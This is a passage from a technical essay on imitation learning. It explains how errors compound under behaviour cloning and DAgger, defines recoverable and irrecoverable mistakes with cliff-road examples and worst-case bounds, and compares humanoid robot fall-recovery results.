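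DAgger learns to copy the expert's action in whatever state the learner has reached, so it can learn the first step of a long recovery even when that step brings no immediate benefit. The upper bound on its gap to the expert still grows with the length of the recovery. With $T=100$ and $\epsilon=0.001$, the bound is 0.1 for a one-step recovery, 0.5 for five steps, 5 for 50 steps and 10 for 100 steps, which is also the bound for behaviour cloning.

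There is therefore no sharp boundary between the middle row and the other two. In this literature, whether a task counts as recoverable depends on how $u$ changes with the horizon. If $u$ stays at 5 when the run is ten times longer, errors can be corrected with little loss. If $u$ also becomes ten times larger, an early error still ruins most of the rest of the run.

### What an error rate of one in a thousand costs

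The learner in the LOOP and CLIFF examples made all its errors on the first step. A more natural case is a learner that has a chance $\epsilon=0.001$ of erring at every step. In CLIFF, it falls at step $t$ if it gets the first $t-1$ decisions right and the next one wrong. It then loses that step and all later ones. The expected number of steps lost is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1)=T-\frac{(1-\epsilon)\big(1-(1-\epsilon)^T\big)}{\epsilon}$$

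Swamy and colleagues use a similar sum in a proof about a two-state problem, with $T-t$ in place of $T-t+1$ because they don't count the step on which the error happens. If each error instead causes loss on a fixed number of steps, and the learner is then as reliable as before, the total loss is approximately that number times $T\epsilon$, ignoring errors that overlap or fall close to the end of the run.

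| Horizon | Steps lost in CLIFF | If each error costs 1 step | If each error costs 5 steps |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 18.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 5,000 | 4,008 | 5 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 9,001 | 10 | 50 |

Going from 100 steps to 200 doubles the loss when errors do little damage and multiplies it by 3.9 in CLIFF. There are two problems with treating that near-quadrupling as the mark of a cliff.

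A policy that never learned to recover can have the same losses as one in an environment where recovery is impossible. Suppose that a single action would lead back after an error, but a behaviour-cloned policy never learned it and incurs a loss of 1 on every step from its first error on. Its expected losses match those in the CLIFF column, 4.9 for 100 steps and 18.8 for 200, even though $u=1$. The bound accounts for this loss through the error rate instead. In 100-step runs, the policy is wrong 4.9% of the time on the states it visits, and $1\times100\times0.049=4.9$. If the expert takes over after the first error, the expected loss over 100 steps drops to about 0.1, whereas in CLIFF it stays at 4.9.

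The other problem is that the near-quadrupling disappears on long runs. Going from 5,000 steps to 10,000 multiplies the loss in CLIFF by only 2.2, because almost every run of either length ends in a fall and most of the extra steps are spent at the bottom. A developer who tested only at these lengths would see the loss grow roughly in proportion to the horizon, as the textbook account predicts for errors that are easy to correct.

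### Why growth is a poor test

Rajaraman and colleagues prove that quadratic growth can be unavoidable for a learner trained only on recordings, even when one action undoes any error. Their construction starts from a task with a bad state and adds a single action that leads out of it. The expert never visits the bad state, so the recordings don't show which action leads out, and the learner has to guess. In LOOP, a learner that tossed a coin in the unfamiliar state would soon escape. Here the bad state has at least as many actions as the run has steps, so the learner may well never find the right one.

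For a task with $|S|$ states, any learner limited to $N$ recorded runs can have a gap of order $|S|T^2/N$, up to the maximum of $T$, even with $\mu=1$. A learner that can question the expert during $N$ runs of its own can reduce the gap to order $\mu|S|T/N$. With $\mu=1$, 10 states, 100 steps and 10,000 runs, the gap is 10 without questions and 0.1 with them, ignoring constant factors.

The worst-case gap can also grow linearly where recovery is impossible. Foster and colleagues' guarantee for behaviour cloning doesn't depend on whether the learner can recover. If its conditions hold and a run can lose at most $T$, the gap grows only in proportion to $T$, even in CLIFF, where the learner still can't recover from the mistakes it makes.

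So behaviour cloning's loss can grow quadratically when $u=1$ and linearly when $u=T$. This growth depends on the data, the policies the learner can represent and how it guesses in unfamiliar states. The recoverability constant, which is what distinguishes a compounding error from an irrecoverable mistake, depends on these only through the set of states the learner can reach.

The value of $\mu$ also helps in deciding what data to buy. Li and Zhang compare ordinary recordings with expert labels on states the learner has reached, and assume that one such label costs $C$ times as much as one recorded state and action, with $C \ge 1$. Their algorithm, STAGGER, is a version of DAgger that collects a single label after each run. For the same money, its guarantee is better than behaviour cloning's if $C$ is well below $R/\mu$. In a task where a run can lose up to 1,000 and no error adds more than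 5 to the loss, labels could be worth buying at many times the price of recordings, as long as $C$ stays well below 200. On a cliff, $\mu$ is close to $R$, so the comparison gives no reason to pay extra for labels.

Li and Zhang also tested STAGGER on four simulated control tasks of 1,000 steps each. On several of them, it matched or beat behaviour cloning while using half as many labelled states. The gains were smaller on Ant and Hopper, the easier tasks. These results all assume that the learner can represent the expert's policy.

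### Measuring it on a real policy

Anyone with a simulator and an expert that can act in it can turn the definition of $u$ into a direct test. The tester saves the state in which the learner errs and has the expert continue from there, once after the learner's action and once after the expert's own. The tester repeats both runs if the outcome is partly random, then compares the average costs. The difference is how much that error adds to the cost.

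Finding $u$ itself is harder because it is a maximum. Sampled errors give only a lower bound on $u$, and one unguarded bend that no test run reached could make it far higher. The average loss an error adds, assuming the expert takes over afterwards, may be more useful for predicting the total loss. Before step 3 of the derivation introduces $u$, the imitation gap exactly equals the expected sum of these added losses over the learner's errors.

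Suppose a car makes one error on average in a run of 1,000 steps. Of every 100 errors, 99 lose one step each and one sends the car over an edge, losing 500 steps on average. The expected loss is about 6 steps per run, of which 5 come from the falls. With $u=1{,}000$, the bound on the loss is 1,000 steps, which is useless here because no run can lose more than that. Measuring the loss from each kind of error separately shows that one error in a hundred causes most of the damage.

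Recent experiments have begun to measure what happens after an error, mostly with the learner still in control. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) tracks how errors spread from individual states in policies that predict several actions at a time, both when the policy finishes the sequence without new observations and when it uses them to plan again. Errors clearly shrank in few states, and growth was common among the states where the measurement gave a clear answer. The rate varied from state to state. It also depended on the length of the measurement, because short windows mainly covered the initial growth, while longer ones included the levelling off that followed. This is good evidence against assuming that a cloned policy will correct itself, but it doesn't give a value for $u$, since an expert might have stopped the growth at once.

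*Beyond Conservatism* (2026) comes closer to a yes-or-no test of recovery. In PointMaze, a simulated maze, it counts a state as recoverable if the agent gets back near the expert's path within 15 steps, and it uses imagined runs of the learner's own policy to train a predictor of recoverability. Predictions improved when the imagined runs were longer. The learner's own ability to return is the right thing to predict when a method has to decide where the learner can safely explore. But a failed test still doesn't show whether the agent never learned the way back or no way back exists. Repeating the test with the expert in control would distinguish the two cases, at least for returns that take no more than 15 steps.

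## Why more expert labels do not help after an irrecoverable mistake

In LOOP, an expert label in $s_2$ removes nearly all of the learner's loss. In CLIFF, even a million labels in the absorbing state $s_x$ would leave the policy's loss unchanged. The argument for this relies on premises that can fail, even though the conclusion seems obvious for a car in a ravine. Labels from the ravine can also make a policy worse.

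### The argument and its premises

1. A label gives the action the expert would take in a state. It contains nothing about what that action, or any other, would cost.
2. A label lowers the learner's cost only by changing what the learner does in that state.
3. In an absorbing bad state, every action has the same cost-to-go.
4. Labels collected in an absorbing bad state therefore cannot lower the learner's cost.

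The same result follows from writing the imitation gap as a sum over decisions, where each term is the loss that a decision adds if the expert takes over right after it. At the bottom of the cliff, every decision adds zero, whether or not the expert would have made it, so correcting those decisions can't reduce the gap.

DAgger's labels contain only actions. An expert could also supply costs, for instance by reporting that a run is irrecoverable after a certain point. This would mainly help with the decision that made it so, and the learner would need a method that can use the costs, such as Ross and Bagnell's AggreVaTe, which trains on the expert's cost-to-go.

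The weakest part of the argument is the idea that a label matters only in its own state. This is true of a learner that stores a separate action for every state, but a neural network uses the same weights everywhere, so a label from one state can change what it does in another. Rajaraman and colleagues show how much this can matter when the expert chooses actions by a linear rule over $d$ features. If the rule can differ at every step, they guarantee a gap of at most order $dT^2/N$ for behaviour cloning from $N$ recorded runs, ignoring logarithms. If one rule applies throughout, each run supplies $T$ examples of it, and a suitable learner can reduce the gap to order $dT/N$. In principle, labels from a ravine could help a learner estimate such a shared rule, but if all actions there are equally useless, the expert has no reason to choose informative ones.

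The third premise needs the word "bad" as well as "absorbing". In one construction in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, a run never leaves its starting state, and only the expert's action earns a reward there, so a single label at the start could save the whole run. Even in a ravine, some actions may be better than others, since a driver can switch off the engine before the car catches fire. If each step there incurs a loss between 0.5 and 1 depending on what the driver does, good labels could halve the loss in the ravine, although nothing would bring the car back to the road. The conclusion holds in full only when no action makes any difference.

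### How labels from the ravine can do harm

Ross and Bagnell argued in 2014 that DAgger may even learn to drive off the cliff, because it counts every disagreement with the expert equally. If the expert would go straight ahead after a fall, its behaviour in the ravine is very easy to copy, so a learner that drives off the cliff at once will match the expert's actions for the rest of the run.

Suppose the road is so difficult that no available policy matches the expert in more than 95% of the states on it. The best policy that stays on the road makes five errors in a 100-step run, and each error loses one step. Another policy drives over the edge on its first step and then goes straight, as the expert would there.

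| Policy | Disagreements per run | Error rate on its own states | Steps lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stays on the road | 5 | 5% | 5 |
| Drives off at once | 1 | 1% | 100 |

The second policy, which falls, is five times better by the measure that DAgger is meant to reduce. The bound $uT\epsilon$ also puts the two policies in the wrong order. With $u=100$, it is 100 for the policy that falls and 500 for the one that doesn't.

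The composition of the dataset has the same effect. If early policies fall after 10 of 100 steps, nine-tenths of the labels they add come from the ravine, and all of those ravine labels are "straight ahead". A learner that can't fit everything then gains more by getting those labels right than by getting the bends right. A developer who chooses the final policy by its rate of disagreement with the expert won't notice this problem, but would see it immediately by measuring the cost of each run.

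This harm depends on misspecification, meaning that no available policy matches the expert everywhere. If one did, it would agree with the expert on the road and in the ravine, and the learner would have nothing to trade off. Ross and Bagnell therefore describe the danger as a poor trade-off between inevitable mistakes, and suggest that even a crude estimate of the cost-to-go could help. Ending each run at the fall would also keep the useless labels out of the dataset, if someone or something can detect the fall.

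### A lower bound for learners that can ask

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* shows that, in the worst case, no algorithm can use its questions better than DAgger does. The proof uses a family of problems that resemble CLIFF but have many states on the road. One of these is common and $|S|-2$ are rare. The remaining state, $b$, is bad. While a run stays on the road, its next state is random, and each rare state comes up with probability $1/(N+1)$, where $N$ is the number of runs available for learning. For each state and step, the expert has a single action, which earns a reward of 1 and keeps the run on the road. Every other action leads to $b$, which gives no reward and has no exit.

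Consider first a learner with $N$ recordings.

1. The probability that a given rare state never appears at a given step in any of the recordings is $\big(1-\tfrac{1}{N+1}\big)^N$, or about 0.37.
2. At each step on the road, the learner therefore has a chance of about $0.37(|S|-2)/(N+1)$ of meeting a state whose label it has never seen. The proof picks the expert's actions at random, so the learner can only guess, and it guesses wrong at least half the time.
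3. The chance of an error at each step is thus of order $|S|/N$, and an error costs that step and all later ones. Over a whole run, the expected loss is of order $|S|T^2/N$, up to the maximum of $T$.

With 10 rare states, two actions per state and 1,000 recordings, the learner has about a 0.0018 chance of making an error at each step. It loses an average of 8.7 steps in a 100-step run and 33 in a 200-step run.

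Now suppose the learner has no recordings but can act for $N$ runs and ask the expert for its action in every state it reaches. If it takes the expert's action, it stays on the road and sees another state, but any other action sends it to $b$, where it learns nothing more in that run. A learner that leaves the road at step 10 of 100 gets ten useful labels instead of 100. The most informative strategy is to follow the expert every time, which produces an ordinary demonstration. In these problems, being able to query the expert therefore helps the learner no more than having $N$ recordings.

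This result is stronger than the earlier examples of quadratic growth because its bound applies to every algorithm. In Ross and Bagnell's 2010 example, a particular policy with error rate $\epsilon$ loses about $T^2\epsilon$, but behaviour cloning would find a perfect policy from a single recording.

DAgger often does better than behaviour cloning in practice, despite this lower bound. Rajaraman and colleagues attribute the bound to the absorbing state and call the example pathological, because even an expert placed in that state could never leave it. Real drivers often can recover, and the better rate of $\mu|S|T/N$ for a learner that can query the expert depends on such recovery.

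In the proof, the learner runs each new policy once, uses the expert's labels to estimate how often that policy errs on its own states, and updates the policy. After $N$ rounds, choosing one of the $N$ policies at random for each run gives an expected error rate of order $|S|/N$. This step doesn't require recoverability, so the labels reduce disagreement just as well on a cliff road. Recoverability matters only in the next step, where the bound $\mu T\epsilon$ converts disagreement into cost. If $\mu=T$, the resulting bound is of order $|S|T^2/N$, which the learner could have achieved from recordings alone.

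The two rates differ by a factor of $T/\mu$, in favor of questions. In a run of 100 steps, this factor is 100 when $\mu=1$, 20 when $\mu=5$ and 2 when $\mu=50$. Both rates are worst-case and omit constants, so a factor of 2 may make no difference in practice.

### What knowledge of the dynamics adds

A learner can do better if it knows in advance how every action changes the state. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* considers a learner with $N$ recordings of a deterministic expert, a finite set of states, and exact knowledge of the transition probabilities and of how runs start. Its algorithm, MIMIC-MD, has an expected gap of at most order

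$$\min\left(\frac{|S|T^{3/2}}{N},\;T\sqrt{\frac{|S|}{N}}\right)$$

MIMIC-MD divides the recordings into two halves. It copies the expert in states that appear in the first half. It uses the second half to estimate where the expert goes in runs that include a state missing from the first half. It then chooses actions for the missing states so that its own runs, computed from the known dynamics, match those estimates as closely as possible.

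In *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) proved that with at least three states, the best possible worst-case growth of the gap with the horizon $T$ is $T^{3/2}$. They found better rates in some cases where the expert is optimal for the true reward. With three states and a reward only at the end of the run, for example, the gap can be of order $1/N$ whatever the horizon, ignoring logarithms. But if the learner doesn't know the dynamics, an optimal expert doesn't improve the worst case.

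The table compares the worst-case rates, without constants and logarithms. The example has 10 states, 100 steps, 10,000 runs and, where it applies, $\mu=1$.

| What the learner has | Limit on the damage from one error | Gap | Example |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Recordings | None | $\lvert S\rvert T^2/N$ | 10 |
| Answers from the expert | None | $\lvert S\rvert T^2/N$ | 10 |
| Recordings | $\mu$ | $\lvert S\rvert T^2/N$ | 10 |
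| Answers from the expert | $\mu$ | $\mu\lvert S\rvert T/N$ | 0.1 |
| Recordings and exact dynamics | None | $\lvert S\rvert T^{3/2}/N$ | 1 |

The last row assumes no recoverability, but it is consistent with the argument about labels, because in the problems with the state $b$, knowing the dynamics helps the learner before it makes a mistake. The learner can work out that every action but one leads to $b$, and the recordings show that the expert never goes there. It can therefore pick the remaining action even in a state it has never seen. Rajaraman and colleagues explain the improvement as planning, where a learner that knows how the world responds can get back to the road after a mistake. That explanation can't apply to these problems, because there is no way back from $b$.

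This information concerns the consequences of actions, and no number of labels from $b$ would provide it. It also has to be accurate, because the guarantee tolerates approximate dynamics but their errors add to the gap. For example, if a simulator puts the edge of the road half a metre too far out, the error affects the learner's decisions near the edge, where it relies on the simulator most.

### The error rate at the brink

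Suppose a learner receives expert labels in every state it could reach, but still has a small error rate $\kappa$ at the brink, the state where one wrong action is fatal. Swamy and colleagues analyse an example with two states. The expert always stays in the good state, while the wrong action leads to a bad state, where each step incurs a loss of 1. The bad state has only one action, so the learner can make errors only in the good state. Even so, they prove that the learner's imitation gap is at least of order $\kappa T^2$.

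The learner would need an error rate of order $\kappa/T$ at the brink to bring the gap down to order $\kappa T$. The next table shows what this means for a developer who will accept an average loss of 1% of the steps in a run. In the middle column, the learner loses one step for each error. In the last column, it loses all the remaining steps, which gives a loss of about $\kappa T^2/2$.

| Horizon | Allowed error rate, recoverable task | Allowed error rate at the brink |
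|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 1% | 0.02% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.002% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.0002% |

To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.0002%, a tester needs about 1.5 million error-free visits to a state where the irrecoverable mistake is possible.

Whether training can reach them depends on how often the same decision recurs. In the two-state example, the learner faces the same choice at every step on the road, so longer demonstrations also supply more labels for it. The bound by Foster and colleagues, in which the error probability does not depend on the horizon, relies on the same effect. If every step brings a new state where a mistake is irrecoverable, each with its own correct action, the number of demonstrations has to grow in proportion to the horizon to keep the error probability from rising.

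### Labels collected before the fall

Expert labels can still help on a cliff road, and the most valuable are those that prevent a fall, because a fall ruins the rest of the run. In the earlier CLIFF example, where the learner has a 0.1 chance of falling on the first of 100 steps, halving that chance would cut the expected loss from 10 to 5.

But the expert's recordings already contain the state where that decision takes place. Interactive supervision adds labels in states the expert doesn't visit, and in CLIFF the only such state is $s_x$. The only extra labels it provides for that decision come from the steps before each fall, and ordinary recordings would have supplied such labels too.

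Expert labels help more on the mountain road, because a drifting car crosses a strip between the lane centre and the edge before it falls. The careful driver rarely enters this strip but could easily leave it. Labels collected there can teach the car to turn back, so interactive supervision can prevent a fall that starts as a drift. It protects much less against a single wrong turn that takes the car from a familiar position straight over the edge.

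The learner also has to make good use of the labels. Swamy and colleagues trained a simulated drone to fly through a forest by imitating an expert that took several routes around the trees. A learner that copied the average action flew into the tree the expert was avoiding, since the average of left and right is straight ahead. DAgger received corrections on the learner's own states, but it still aimed for the average and hit the first tree it met. A variant called DAeQuIL got through when its loss rewarded swerving in either direction. This was a toy problem, and the researchers chose that loss knowing what the obstacle was, but the drone failed while it still had good actions available and an expert to point them out.

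### Matching the states the expert visits

Another family of methods needs no further labels from the expert. The learner acts in the environment, and an algorithm compares the states and actions in the learner's runs with those in the expert's recordings. Swamy and colleagues call this reward matching. A discriminator selects the reward function that best separates the two sets of runs, and the learner changes its policy until even the best such function barely separates them. If the remaining difference averages $\epsilon$ per step, the imitation gap is at most of order $\epsilon T$. This holds for every task, including CLIFF, so the method seems to avoid the quadratic loss without assuming that the learner can recover from mistakes.

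The $\epsilon$ in the new bound measures a different error from the $\epsilon$ in the older one. In CLIFF, the discriminator penalises the wrong action and then every step the learner spends in $s_x$, where the expert never goes. For the learner with a 0.1 chance of falling at the first of 100 steps, the older bound uses an error rate of 0.001 and gives $T^2\epsilon=10$. The discriminator finds a difference of 0.1 per step, so the new bound gives $\epsilon T=10$. The results match because the new $\epsilon$ already includes one factor of $T$.

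If the learner has a 0.001 chance of falling at every step, the difference per step rises from 0.049 in a run of 100 steps to 0.094 in a run of 200, even though the learner is equally reliable at the brink in both. To keep the difference constant as runs get longer, the error rate would have to shrink roughly as $1/T$, as in the two-state example. Swamy and colleagues make this connection and conclude that reward matching does not solve the problem in tasks where one error can ruin the rest of the run.

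Reward matching has an advantage over DAgger on a cliff road. It penalizes a policy for all the time it spends at the bottom after a fall, so the policy can't improve its score by driving off early. But the learner has to act in a simulator or the real world during training, and it may fall many times before it learns to stay on the road. The search is also harder, because the learner has to choose all its actions together, taking into account where each one leads. With two possible actions at each of 20 steps and a different state after every choice, it has to search about a million sequences, compared with 40 options if it only had to pick an action in one given state at each step.

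## Borderline cases: recoverable by whom, by when and at what cost

Nobody can leave the bad state in CLIFF, but anyone who knows the right action can leave the one in LOOP at once. Many real errors are harder to classify, because people can disagree about which behaviours are available, which costs count and how far ahead to look.

### When the cost function ignores the fall

If we count only disagreements with the expert, the recoverability constant $u$ is at most 1 even when a car is beside a ravine, so the definition would class driving over the edge as a recoverable mistake.

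Counting disagreements with the expert is the right measure for some tasks. Ross and colleagues also tested DAgger on reading scanned words one character at a time, where a wrong character counts as one error and the program can still get the next one right. Disagreement is the wrong measure on a mountain road, because a fall is irrecoverable. A small $u$ computed from disagreement shows only that the expert's actions are easy to match again after an error.

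A developer can make a similar mistake by ending the run when the car falls. Suppose each step adds a penalty of 1 until the car reaches its destination, which is 50 steps away. If the simulator stops at the fall and adds no further penalty, falling at the first step gives a total of 1, while driving to the destination gives 50. Ending runs early keeps useless labels out of the training data, but the total penalty still has to include the steps that the fall cut off.

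### Two roads to the same place

Ross and Bagnell describe a driver who can reach a goal by a short, very narrow road between cliffs or by a longer road with no cliffs. The expert takes the short road and arrives sooner. The learner cannot represent any policy that gets down the narrow road without falling, but it can represent some that are safe on the long road.

Suppose a run has 100 steps, each costing 1 until the car arrives. The narrow road takes 20 steps and the long road takes 60. The cost-to-go at the fork then depends on who drives afterwards:

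| Turn taken at the fork | Expert drives on | Best learnable policy drives on |
|---|---:|---:|
| Narrow road | 20 | 100 |
| Long road | 60 | 60 |

If the car can't turn round, taking the narrow road is an irrecoverable mistake for the learner, even though it is the best choice for the expert. A method that learns from the expert's cost-to-go chooses the narrow road by the cliffs, because that cost is 20 there and 60 for the alternative. Ross and Bagnell present this as a limitation of their algorithm, though they call such cases pathological.

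Splitting the imitation gap into the loss from each decision misattributes the loss here. At the fork the learner does what the expert does, so that decision adds nothing to the gap, and the whole loss of 80 is assigned to the steering errors along the narrow road. This learner could not have avoided those errors once it was on the narrow road, but it could have chosen differently at the fork.

The verdict can also change as the learner improves. If its chance of falling somewhere on the narrow road is $p$, the expected cost of that road is $20+80p$, which is less than 60 when $p$ is below one half. Over 20 steps, that requires the chance of falling at each step to be less than about 3.4%. A learner below that rate should copy the expert's turn.

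### Recovery by any policy

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues study learners that can't match their expert, and compare each with the best policy it could carry out. They ask where such a learner should practise. Some algorithms save time by starting practice runs in states from the expert's demonstrations instead of at the beginning of the task. This can waste effort in two ways. A humanoid robot may be able to finish a backflip from the halfway point but never get that far. A robot arm may bring a peg to a hole as the expert did, then fail to insert it because it has no sense of touch.

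They tested this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, placing a barrier across the route the expert had taken. Their algorithm, GUITAR, started practice runs in states visited by the best policy the learner could carry out. It was the only interactive method they tried that solved the maze. But a developer who already had that policy would not need to search for it, so in practice the states would have to come from something weaker, such as a robot's earlier, clumsier attempts.

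The guarantee depends on the policy completeness error, $\epsilon_\Pi$. This is the largest difference, over all policies and reward functions, between the improvement that the best possible actions would bring in the states used for practice and the improvement that the learner's own policies can achieve there. Misspecification then adds at most $T\epsilon_\Pi$ to the imitation gap. This bound grows linearly with the horizon $T$ if $\epsilon_\Pi$ stays constant, but $\epsilon_\Pi$ can itself be as large as $T$.

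Espinosa-Dice and colleagues point out that this analysis overlooks whether any policy can recover from a mistake. On a cliff no policy can, and $\epsilon_\Pi$ does not capture that because it concerns the practice states, not the states a learner reaches through its own errors. They also leave open whether the expert's ability to recover is the right measure of difficulty for a learner that can't match the expert. The two roads suggest that the expert's ability isn't enough. Better sensors or a larger model might help if some policy could recover but the learner can't represent it, whereas if no policy could recover, the learner has to avoid the mistake in the first place.

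### A fall that costs 100 and a walk back

Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning (learning from rewards by trial and error) includes a well-known cliff example in its section on *Q-learning*. An agent walks across a grid from a start to a goal, with a cliff along the edge between them. Each move gives a reward of −1. Stepping off the cliff gives −100 and returns the agent to the start.

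In the usual grid of four rows and twelve columns, the shortest route runs along the edge and takes 13 moves. An agent that falls incurs a penalty of 100 and then needs another 13 moves, so the fall adds between 100 and 111 to its total cost, depending on how far it had got. Giving the agent more time doesn't increase that figure. In CLIFF, however, a fall on the first step costs 100 in a run of 100 steps and 10,000 in a run of 10,000. The gridworld fall is therefore recoverable despite its high cost. The agent can't undo the penalty, but its future cost returns to 13.

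The textbook uses this grid to compare two algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA. Both keep an estimate $Q(S,A)$ of the total reward that follows from taking action $A$ in state $S$. After each move, they adjust the estimate using the reward $R$ and the next state $S'$:

$$\text{Q-learning:}\quad Q(S,A)\leftarrow Q(S,A)+\alpha\big[R+\gamma\max_a Q(S',a)-Q(S,A)\big]$$

$$\text{SARSA:}\quad Q(S,A)\leftarrow Q(S,A)+\alpha\big[R+\gamma\,Q(S',A')-Q(S,A)\big]$$

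$\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment, and $\gamma$, the weight on future reward, is 1 in this task. Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, while SARSA uses the value of $A'$, the action the agent actually takes next.

The difference matters because both agents explore, choosing a random move 10% of the time. One random move in four is towards the cliff, so an agent on the edge has a 2.5% chance of falling at each step, or about 22% over the ten cells above the cliff. Each fall adds more than 100 to the total penalty, so this risk adds over 20 to the average penalty for a crossing. Walking along the top row instead takes only four extra moves.

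Q-learning calculates its estimates as if the agent will always make the best move from the next state on, so they leave out falls caused by the agent's random moves. It learns the correct values for the shortest route, which runs along the edge, and sometimes falls off while following it. SARSA's estimates include the random moves, so it learns a longer, safer route and collects more reward during training. If the agents gradually stop exploring, both end up taking the route along the edge.

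In the gridworld, Q-learning makes the same assumption as a learner that relies on the expert's cost-to-go at the fork. Both value a state as if a more reliable policy were about to take over. The gridworld agent can try again after it falls, so the assumption harms it repeatedly instead of once.

### Too few steps left to recover

Suppose an error at step $t$ takes the agent out of its good state, each step outside that state adds 1 to the loss, and returning takes $k$ steps. The error adds $\min(k,\,T-t)$ to the loss if recovery starts at once, and $T-t$ if the agent cannot return. These are equal when fewer than $k$ steps remain, so a late error is irrecoverable within the run but also adds little loss.

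On a short task, this can make a slow recovery hard to distinguish from none. The table gives the average cost of a single error that is equally likely at every step:

| Horizon | Return takes 50 steps | No way back |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 37 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 49 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 5,000 |

Late errors do little harm only if the penalty builds up step by step. Suppose instead that a robot is penalized only at a deadline, when it loses everything if it is out of place. An error then ruins the run if fewer than $k$ steps remain, and does no harm if it comes earlier.

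How long recovery takes also depends on the policy. In *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots*, He, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot, to stand up from lying on its back. The learned policy took about 6 seconds, compared with 11 for the manufacturer's controller. If the robot fell 8 seconds before a deadline, it could recover in time only with the learned policy.

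The end of a run may also be only a convention. If a robot starts its next task from wherever it finished the last one, an error that seemed minor because the run was ending does its harm in the next run instead.

### Falls that robots learned to get up from

*Learning to Get Up Across Morphologies* (2025) describes a humanoid that can't stand up after a fall as "effectively out of play" in RoboCup, a football competition for robots. Engineers traditionally scripted the movements for getting up separately for each robot, and the scripts often failed from unfamiliar positions. In a ten-minute task with 50 decisions a second, a robot makes 30,000 decisions. If it falls halfway through and can't stand up, it loses the remaining 15,000. With the same motors and on the same floor, it loses about 300 if it can stand up in 6 seconds.

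Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ROOF*, made the problem harder by placing obstacles on top of the fallen robot. They trained a policy for the G1 in simulation, rewarded it for reducing the overlap between the robot and the obstacle, and left it to learn whether to crawl out or push the obstacle away. They tested the policy and three existing controllers from the same fallen positions. A trial counted as a success if the robot stood up within 20 seconds and stayed up for 3 more.

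| Controller | Flat ground | Under a plate that only lifts | Under a loose plate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lu and colleagues | 100% | 88.5% | 98.6% |
| HoST | 98.7% | 59.8% | 80.9% |
| HumanUP (He, Dong and colleagues) | 97.6% | 34.4% | 74.4% |
| Combined walking and recovery controller | 68.1% | 2.1% | 4.9% |

Under the plate that only lifts, the new policy's success rate was 54 percentage points higher than HumanUP's, so in at least 54% of those trials it recovered from a position in which HumanUP failed. The older controllers had never trained with obstacles, so the table doesn't show which training method is better. Retraining the new policy without the reward for making room is a cleaner comparison, and it cut the success rate under this plate from 88.5% to 18.9%.

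The policy got a real G1 robot to its feet in all 20 attempts on open floor and in 95 of 150 under obstacles. It freed the robot from under a table in 27 of 35 attempts, but from under a board and a ladder in only 7 of 29. An arm could slip between the ladder's rungs, and a rung then caught the forearm as the robot rose. The policy senses only the robot's own joints and movement, without cameras or touch sensors. The 22 failures therefore show only that this policy couldn't free the robot within 20 seconds. A policy that could see the ladder might have done better.

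Extra weight makes recovery less likely by degrees. In *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025), Xu, Li and colleagues compared HoST with their own controller, FIRM, on simulated robots carrying different loads:

| Load | HoST | FIRM |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 kg | 78.4% | 75.6% |
| 12 kg | 61.0% | 72.6% |
| 15 kg | 35.6% | 60.2% |
| 20 kg | 5.0% | 21.2% |

No single weight in the table separates recoverable falls from irrecoverable ones, and the decline is slower with FIRM than with HoST. (At some weight the motors would be too weak for any controller.)

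Success rates also leave out the damage done by falling and getting up. If the cost function counts only time on the floor, a robot that stands up with a cracked sensor has recovered. He, Dong and colleagues found that the manufacturer's controller heated the G1's arm motors significantly, while their own put more of the load on the stronger legs. In the most strained 5% of Lu and colleagues' simulated obstacle trials, one joint spent at least 16 of 23 seconds pushing hard while barely moving. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses the fall itself, with a policy that takes over when someone pushes a G1 and braces the robot to protect its critical parts.

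### The definition, with its terms filled in

A mistake is irrecoverable relative to an agent, a cost function, a horizon and a set of available actions, and it can be more or less so. Let $B$ be the set of policies that the agent could carry out with the actions open to it. With $n$ decisions left, the unavoidable loss from action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\Delta_n(s,a)=\min_{\pi\in B}Q_n^{\pi}(s,a)-\min_{a'}\,\min_{\pi\in B}Q_n^{\pi}(s,a')$$

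The first term is the lowest cost the agent can still achieve after the action, and the second is the lowest it could have achieved with any action. If $B$ contains only the expert, and the expert always picks its own best action, the largest $\Delta$ over the states the learner can reach is $u$. At the fork, taking the narrow road has $\Delta=0$ if $B$ contains the expert and $\Delta=40$ if $B$ contains only policies the learner can represent.

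The G1 trials give a rough idea of the degrees. Suppose each second not standing costs 1, a successful recovery takes the full 20 seconds, and a failed one loses the rest of the task. Taking the hardware success rates at face value, a fall has these average costs in seconds:

| Where the robot falls | 30 seconds left | 5 minutes left | 1 hour left |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Open floor | 20 | 20 | 20 |
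| Under a table | 22 | 84 | 838 |
| Under a board and ladder | 28 | 232 | 2,736 |

With 30 seconds left, the three falls cause nearly the same loss. With an hour left, the fall under the ladder causes more than a hundred times the loss of the one on open floor. If someone could lift the ladder away after a minute, and the robot then stood up within 20 seconds, the loss from that fall would drop to about 66 seconds, whether the task had five minutes left or an hour.

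## Drift and the limits of recovery in continuous control

A robot's motors can only push so hard, and that alone can create a point of no return, with no ravine or ladder involved. One small system shows both failures. Its state is a single number $x$, the distance from where the system should be, and

$$x_{t+1}=1.25\,x_t+a_t,\qquad -1\le a_t\le 1$$

Without correction, $x$ grows by a quarter at each step, much as a falling pole tips faster the further it leans. The action $a$ can push $x$ back by at most 1 per step.

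### Where drift becomes irrecoverable

An uncorrected error of 0.1 grows to 3.55 after 16 steps and 4.44 after 17. It becomes irrecoverable at 4, where the strongest push only cancels the growth, so the system can stay there but never return to zero. The strongest push reduces an error of 3.9 to $1.25\times3.9-1=3.875$, but an error of 4.1 still grows to $1.25\times4.1-1=4.125$.

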